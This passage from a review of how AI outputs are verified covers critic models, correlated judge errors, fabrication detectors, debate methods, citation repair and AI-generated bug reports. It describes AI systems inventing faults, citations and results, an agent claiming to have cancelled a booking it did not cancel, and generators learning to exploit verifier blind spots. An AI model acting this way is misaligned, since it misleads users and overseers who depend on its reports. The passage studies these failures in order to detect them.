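Qiu and Gill then rewrote the prompts so that disagreements had to be settled with code. The critic could agree, cite code that contradicted a comment, or raise a concern that it couldn't support with code. If it raised such a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug or drop the comment, whereas before a confident reply without a citation had been enough.

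F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533. The rule may do less well on new changes, because the researchers wrote it after studying failures on this benchmark and appear to have scored it on the same 100 changes. They also give no margins of error. F1 can't be read as a count of invented faults, because a valid comment lowers the score if no human made the same one.

The same researchers tested six ways of writing code on 105 programming tasks. The coder passed 77 percent of them whether it worked alone, criticised its own work or had one reviewer, and 75 percent with two reviewers. It passed 82 percent with three reviewers and a merging model, and 87 percent with the reviewer and critic. Qiu and Gill attribute the 87 percent result to the interaction between the two roles. But the two best methods were the only ones that let the coder revise its work more than once, which could explain some or all of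 the gain.

On larger repair tasks, the reviewer and critic raised the success rate from 71.6 to 75.2 percent. They also caused some failures. In one task, the reviewer produced a question, unrelated to the request, about what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not reject the question, and the coder responded with extra changes that broke a repair it had got right when working alone.

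### Verifiers that share errors

Suppose a critic misses an invented claim 20 percent of the time, and a second critic is equally good (made-up figures). If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance becomes

p² + ρ × p(1 − p),

where p is the chance that one critic misses the claim. For ρ = 0.56 this is about 13 percent. The second critic then catches only about a third of what the first one misses, instead of four fifths.

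Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models picked the better response from pairs in which the right choice was known. They were right 92 percent of the time on average, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

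A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For three judges and ρ = 0.56, it gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google, and 0.07 between a leading model and a small open model. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised n_eff from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three leading models from different companies, voting without the others, reached 93.3 percent. A critic that is less similar to the others but much weaker can therefore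 add information without improving the verdict.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

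All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9 percent of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99 percent of the pairs they all agreed on. On all 1,000 pairs, the majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But when Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, that disagreement explained only a small part of the correlation between the models' errors.

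Both studies measured wrong verdicts. Models that reach the same wrong verdict might still name different faults, so comparing the faults could expose some fabrications that a vote on the verdict would miss.

### Ten reviewers and one test

In Agarwal (2026), *Refute-or-Promote*, language models spent 31 days looking for defects in widely used software and technical standards. Some models proposed possible defects and others tried to refute them. In an early project, ten dedicated reviewers unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in an encryption library. They had all made the same false assumption about how the program behaved, so more reviews based on that assumption wouldn't have exposed the error. A fresh copy of a model then refuted the claim by compiling the library and running a short test.

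Agarwal responded by adding a testing stage. Across all projects, the reviews rejected about 79 percent of some 171 candidates. This rate shows how strict the process was, but not how many rejections were correct. The reviewers unanimously rejected a real defect because they thought it couldn't matter in practice. The finding was kept only because a person overrode them, after another model with a different task had found evidence that the defect did matter.

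Models from the same family as the proposers made most of the rejections. A critic from another family made about 3 percent, but it came last and saw only the candidates that had survived every earlier stage, so that figure is weak evidence of its ability. In one project it found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that the first family had approved.

The evidence has serious limits. One person ran all the projects, changed the process along the way, and assigned the rejections to stages afterwards without a second rater. Agarwal also didn't test the effect of removing each component, so it's unclear how much of the filtering came from the instruction to refute, the fresh context, the second model family or the tests. The encryption library case supports a narrower conclusion, that ten reviews can agree and all be wrong, and that a test can reveal the error.

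### More roles or more evidence

Adding a verifier often adds new information as well as a new role. An experiment in *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of the role. The system looked for security flaws in 435 pairs of functions, each pair containing a flawed function and its repaired version. It first traced how data moved through the code. Using only that trace, a model then argued for and against the presence of a flaw and gave a verdict. The same model, acting as an auditor, could overturn the verdict only by naming a specific mistake in the reasoning. The researchers ran the system with and without the auditor on identical traces.

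The auditor cut false alarms from 60.9 to 36.8 percent of the repaired functions, but it also cut correct detections from 69.0 to 50.3 percent of the flawed ones. Most of this change is the same trade-off that a strict review prompt produces. But d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed functions from repaired ones, rose from about 0.22 to 0.34 (own arithmetic), so the auditor seems to have improved the judgements a little. It overturned 186 verdicts and was right in 56.5 percent of those cases.

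Many of the auditor's mistakes involved flaws where a safeguard was missing. A missing safeguard didn't appear in the trace, which recorded only what the code did, so the auditor tended to dismiss a correct inference as speculation.

Only 1.77 percent of the reasoning mistakes the auditor listed were fabricated evidence. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model confined to a fixed body of evidence misreads that evidence far more often than it fabricates more. This is plausible, but the auditor was the same model as the one it checked, and it did the counting itself. It would have missed any fabrication that it also accepted as real, and the count covers only the verdicts it overturned.

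An experiment in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what extra evidence contributes. Models carried out whole research projects and wrote them up, and human experts labelled the failures in 50 of them. One model judge read only the transcript. Another could also open the logs, code and data, and run the code. The second judge agreed more closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It also found 80.7 percent of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 63.5 percent for the first judge.

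Some of these failures are fabrications that even a careful reader can't detect from the report alone, such as a result that the project's code never produced or a method that nobody ran, according to the logs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to the files, though, because the second judge also followed a detailed checklist and had to redo weak analyses, while the first had a single attempt. Fei and colleagues didn't test a judge with the checklist but without the files.

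Outside evidence is often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Code was available for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38 percent.

### When the check is a program

A program that tests a claim is unaffected by confident wording and doesn't interpret text the way a language model does. The strictest are proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof that passes is valid for the statement as written, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Most contests about texts have no comparable checker.

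Tests can be wrong too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems with tests attached, and flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Others chose 500 tasks from those that passed, and a year later researchers found that 26 of these had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Agarwal reports a test that measured its own calculation instead of the software's behaviour, and so confirmed a flaw that didn't exist.

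Rule-based checkers and model judges tend to err in opposite directions, according to work reviewed in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026). A rule-based checker may reject a correct answer because it can't parse the wording, while a model judge may accept a wrong answer that a generator has learned to make convincing. These errors follow patterns, and in training the pattern can matter more than the error rate. A verifier that accepts 2 percent of wrong answers at random gives a generator little to exploit, but if a verifier always accepts a certain trick, the generator will learn to use it.

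Writing tests by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues had models write them for tasks such as changing an airline booking. The models wrote each test before anyone had attempted the task and without seeing a correct solution. The best version agreed with the official verdicts with a kappa of 0.79 on the booking and customer-service tasks and 0.47 on a set of harder tasks in a computer terminal. When these tests were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work.

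Two of the rules for writing the tests deal directly with fabrication. First, whenever the database can settle a question, the test must use it instead of the agent's account, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. Second, if no available evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, the test must mark that requirement as unchecked rather than use an invented criterion.

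## Catching fabrications afterwards

If nobody could check the claims during a contest, somebody can still check the finished text. This check comes too late to change the verdict, so it discourages fabrication only if a penalty follows. It can still protect people who read the text or act on it.

Decompose-then-verify is the usual method, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes its main steps. Suppose a debater in the made-up lighthouse case wrote, "After coughing for three weeks, the keeper told the owner he would never work for him again."

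1. *Split.* A model divides the sentence into claims that can each be true or false: the keeper coughed for three weeks, and he told the owner he would never work for him again.
2. *Search.* A program looks for passages about each claim, either in the story or, for claims about the world, in a source such as Wikipedia. It finds the cough. For the conversation, it finds only the late payment in March.
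3. *Judge.* Another model reads each claim beside its passages and labels it "supported" or "not supported".
4. *Act.* A program or an editor deletes the unsupported claim, corrects it or flags it for a person.

An event that a model attributes to a story is probably invented if it appears nowhere in the text. "Not supported" is much weaker evidence of fabrication when a claim is checked against the web, because the search may have missed the right page.

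Splitting can go wrong too. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers checked 120 passages by hand and found splitting problems in 11. Five of the splits slightly changed a claim's meaning, and two left a reference unclear, as "he burned it" would be on its own. None added invented content, and correcting the splits barely changed the system's scores. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only if the search finds the right evidence for each part and the labels are reliable. Otherwise, splitting can make the final verdict worse.

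The last step is to delete, correct or flag the fabrication, and each option has a drawback. An editor who deletes the invented conversation also has to reconsider the conclusion that depended on it. Correction can hide the fabrication. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, a system that searches for evidence after a model has written its text, then edits unsupported parts while keeping as much of the original as possible. Such a system might replace the invented conversation with the late payment, which would leave a true but selective argument and no sign that the debater had made anything up. Flagging avoids both problems, but a person has to review every flag.

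### Forty claims and an imperfect detector

Suppose, for illustration, that a transcript contains 4 fabricated claims and 36 true ones, and that a detector flags 80 percent of the fabrications and 10 percent of the true claims. On average, it flags 3.2 fabrications and 3.6 true claims, so only 47 percent of its flags are right. If it catches each fabrication independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

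Competition might double the number of fabrications or the number of claims:

| | Original text | Twice the fabrications | Twice the claims, same share fabricated | Twice the claims, all extra ones true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Fabricated claims | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Fabrications missed | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| True claims flagged | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| All flags | 6.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 10.8 |
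| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 67% | 47% | 30% |
| Chance of missing at least one | 59% | 83% | 83% | 59% |

When the number of fabrications doubles, a larger share of the flags is correct, but the detector is no better and misses twice as many fabrications. In the last column, the longer text gets more flags than the original, although it contains no more fabrications. Someone who counted flags to measure the effect of competition could therefore conclude that competition had caused fabrication when it had only produced more true claims.

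The general rule is

right flags ÷ wrong flags = (fabricated claims ÷ true claims) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

For the original text this is 4/36 × 0.8/0.1, or about 0.89. When fabrications are rare, the first fraction is tiny and even a fairly accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check references. Nobody has measured well what share of references are invented, but if it is 2 percent, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flags would be false alarms. By the formula above, its detection rate must be only about twice its false-alarm rate. Two DeepSeek models detected at least 89 percent of invented references, but at that share under 3 percent of their flags would be right. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each invention it caught.

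### False statements in peer reviews

Peer review is close to hostile review, since the reviewer looks for faults and the paper is the source. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) built a test from real reviews of machine-learning papers. A model rewrote sentences in the reviews to insert false statements, such as a wrong number or a result the paper never reported. Detectors, given the paper or passages from it, then had to find the altered reviews and sentences.

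GPT-5.2 caught 89 percent of the altered reviews, but its overall accuracy was only 58 percent because it also flagged nearly three quarters of the unaltered ones (my calculation, assuming that half the reviews were altered, as the published scores imply). Its accuracy on single sentences was higher, at 80 percent. Four existing verifiers designed for other kinds of text were barely better than chance on whole reviews. Qwen3-32B, an open model, reached 90 percent on reviews and 94 percent on sentences after the researchers trained it on similar alterations. It did about as well when a different model had inserted the falsehoods, so it hadn't just learned one model's style.

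Inserted falsehoods may still be easier to find than natural ones, so two experts read 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, without seeing any detector's output. They found false statements about the paper under review in 20 of them. The last column is my own calculation.

| Detector | False reviews caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of flags that are right |
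|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews | 20 | 252 | 7% |

Claude's results show that a prompted model can do this job with very few false alarms. But with only 20 cases, its detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. The trained Qwen model caught everything the experts had found, and would reduce the number of reviews someone has to read from 1,161 to 272. That makes it useful for screening, but its flags are very poor grounds for accusing a reviewer.

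When Lin and colleagues tested the same trained model on altered reviews from this conference, 87 percent of its flags were right. On the real reviews the share was 7 percent, mostly because real errors are rare. Even if the model had kept the detection and false-alarm rates implied by the test on altered reviews, only about 10 percent of its flags on the real reviews would have been right.

The researchers also ran a trained detector on 13,803 reviews from the conference and inspected 200 consecutive flags, of which only 11 were genuine. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who quoted an exaggerated claim to criticise it. Suppose a paper claims that its method works for every language, and a reviewer writes, "The claim that the method works for every language has no support." A detector that misses the words "The claim that" will flag the review for the paper's exaggeration.

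This weakness would be serious in debate, where honest debaters have to repeat false claims to rebut them. The detector could flag a debater who writes, "My opponent says the keeper threatened the owner, but the story has no such scene," just as it flags the opponent who invented the threat. It needs to record who asserts each claim, and the splitting step can easily lose that information.

Few of the 11 genuine cases look like fabrications as defined here. One reviewer asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it at 0.2, and another called the language model Phi-2 "phi-3". A third misread "maximax" as "minimax" and claimed that the paper contradicted itself. The contradiction didn't exist, but the claim is plausibly a garbled version of something in the paper. The researchers also describe the reviews as human-written, so these cases don't show how often models invent faults.

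Reviews are a hard test because a detector may have to search a long technical paper. The six models tested in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also missed many false statements in ordinary chatbot conversations when given only a prompt.

### Debate as a detector

Competition can also be used to find false claims. *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CFMAD, a method that makes a model argue for every candidate answer. If the candidates are A and B, one copy of the model explains why A is correct and another explains why B is. A critic then tries to persuade each copy that it is wrong, and each copy replies. A judge reads all the exchanges and picks an answer. The idea is that a model tends to repeat its first answer if it only rechecks it, whereas this procedure forces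 it to consider the others.

The researchers say that a justification for a wrong answer inevitably contains fabricated reasoning and false statements, although they don't count any. CFMAD therefore deliberately produces fabrications and relies on the critic to expose them. Here is the share of right answers from GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, on two sets of 300 multiple-choice questions:

| | CosmosQA (reading) | CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) |
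|---|---|---|
| One model reasoning step by step | 78.3% | 74.7% |
| Best rival method | 81.3% | 77.3% |
| CFMAD without the critic | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| CFMAD | 82.7% | 79.3% |

Without the critic, arguing for every answer did not clearly improve on ordinary reasoning, so the gain seems to depend on the critic's attack. CFMAD beat its best rival by 1.0 to 2.8 points on each of the five main tests. On the two sets in the table, its lead was only four questions and six questions, which could be chance. CFMAD used about 2,470 tokens per CommonsenseQA question, compared with about 100 for a single attempt.

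The critic also persuaded honest copies. In an experiment with true-or-false claims, more than half of the debates ended in agreement after one round, even though the researchers had told both copies to hold their positions. Copies defending the false answer conceded about 10 percentage points more often than copies defending the true one. More rounds lowered accuracy, possibly because the models drifted back to their own opinions.

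Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CSMAD*, object that assigning sides in advance can introduce misleading arguments and make the judge's decision harder. Their method at Amazon starts with a claim, such as "Chairs with cotton seats are durable," and writes an opposing one, such as "Chairs with cotton seats wear and tear fast." Two copies of a model each assess one claim and are free to call it true or false. If one copy accepts its claim and the other rejects its claim, they have in effect agreed. If both accept or both reject, they read each other's reasons and reconsider, for at most two rounds. A judge can then decide.

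The opposing claim must actually contradict the original, but in a sample of 300, only 78 percent of the model's first versions did. A small classifier therefore checks each one, and the system replaces any that fail with a plain negation ("Chairs with cotton seats are not durable"). This raised the share to 95.6 percent. Two opposing claims can still both be false, since a cotton seat might last a moderate time, and two correct assessments would then trigger an unnecessary debate.

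The researchers compared the methods on yes-or-no questions rewritten as claims (BoolQ) and on scientific claims (SciFact). The scores are macro F1.

| | Debate without assigned sides | Debate with assigned sides | CFMAD | CSMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| SciFact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 66.3 | 70.4 | 75.2 |
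| SciFact, Qwen3-8B | 59.4 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

CSMAD gained 2.0 points over CFMAD with Claude and more than 4 with Qwen. The paper's abstract lists the gain with Claude as 2.3, which doesn't match these scores. On product claims from Amazon, CSMAD used about 29 percent fewer tokens than CFMAD, and its recall of false claims was 5.6 points higher. The company withheld the absolute figures for that test, so the detector calculation above can't include them.

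These scores only partly support the objection to preset sides. The ordinary debate with assigned sides did worse than the debate without them in three of the four rows, but CFMAD also assigns sides and did better in three of the four. CSMAD's advantage may come as much from a good opposing claim as from the freedom to reject it. When the researchers used only plain negations, its BoolQ score with Claude fell to 79.2, below CFMAD's. Counting false statements in both methods' arguments would test more directly whether preset sides produce more of them.

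### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can add citations while the model writes its answer or after the answer is drafted. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of each kind using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The fairest comparison is probably between the two versions that used standard retrieval, because the more elaborate methods differ in many ways besides timing. Correctness combines citation precision and recall, and coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response.

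| Test | Correctness, during / after | Coverage, during / after | Seconds per item, during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% / 34.0% | 34.0% / 62.0% | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% / 9.3% | 57.7% / 78.0% | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% / 27.2% | 80.2% / 81.4% | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 76.9% / 67.1% | 70.2% / 75.4% | 3.0 / 2.8 |

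Adding citations afterwards gave better coverage on all four tests, but citing during writing was more often correct on three of them and usually faster. The results favoured citing afterwards more clearly with the more elaborate methods. On ALCE, for example, citing afterwards had twice the coverage and correctness in about a third of the time.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work, partly because of a human evaluation of a small model's responses. Averaged over all methods, evaluators found that the sources properly supported every claim in 78 percent of responses with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those with citations written during the answer. Bad citations were still common with both approaches. Evaluators marked 37 percent of responses with citations added afterwards, and 41 percent of the others, for citations that were invented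 or came from outside the reference collection.

A program can also repair quotations after a model has written them. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had two small open models quote a passage after every claim. They compared a prompt alone, constrained decoding, and a repair program that replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. On general questions, Qwen3-8B's score for choosing the right passages was 12.8 out of 100 with the prompt alone, 55.1 with constrained decoding and 61.9 with repair. Repair scored higher than constrained decoding for both models on all three sets of questions, although in one case the prompt alone scored higher than either.

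The repair program measures similarity by dividing the number of words that two passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and it requires a score of at least 0.7. Suppose a debater misquotes the lighthouse story as "In March the owner paid him early", when the real sentence ends with "late". The two versions share six of eight distinct words and score 0.75, so the program would insert the real sentence. The debater's claim about early payment would then appear beside a genuine quotation that contradicts it. The reader would also not know that the debater had misquoted the story, so a contest should keep a record of each repair.

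In both comparisons, the models answered ordinary questions, with no opponent, assigned side or prize. No one has measured how often a program that adds citations to a debater's finished speech would attach a real but misleading source.

### When the recipient has to check

The people who check a text afterwards often had no part in producing it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of security flaws. According to Agarwal, they closed the scheme permanently after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it was receiving more AI-assisted submissions than it could assess.

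At a confirmation rate of 5 percent, maintainers read 19 unconfirmed reports for every confirmed one. If each report takes an hour to read and the bounty is $1,000 (both figures are hypothetical), maintainers spend 20 hours for each real flaw, and senders earn an average of $50 per report. A sender who can generate a report in a minute loses nothing if it fails.

Courts have the same problem with invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers had searched for the decisions and couldn't find them, and the court then had to search too. The judge listed the airline's wasted time and money among the harms, along with the court's time. The fine went to the court, so it didn't compensate the airline.

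Scientific conferences face this problem too. *HALLMARK* reports that GPTZero, a detection software company, counted 53 affected papers among 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025. That is about 1 percent of papers, but the share of references is probably far lower, because a paper can cite dozens of works. A conference that checked every reference automatically would therefore get mostly false alarms, which its staff or the papers' authors would have to deal with.

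Neither the curl case nor the court case shows that competition caused the fabrications, although both have features of a contest. A bounty rewards people for finding faults, and one of the lawyers in *Mata* had asked ChatGPT to argue his client's side of a legal point and then to supply supporting cases. But an unconfirmed security report may be an honest mistake, and a chatbot can invent a court decision in response to a neutral question. To find out whether the bounty mattered, researchers would have to give the same models the same code with and without a reward for finding flaws, then count the invented flaws. For the court case, they would have to ask for decisions on both sides of the question and compare the number of fakes.
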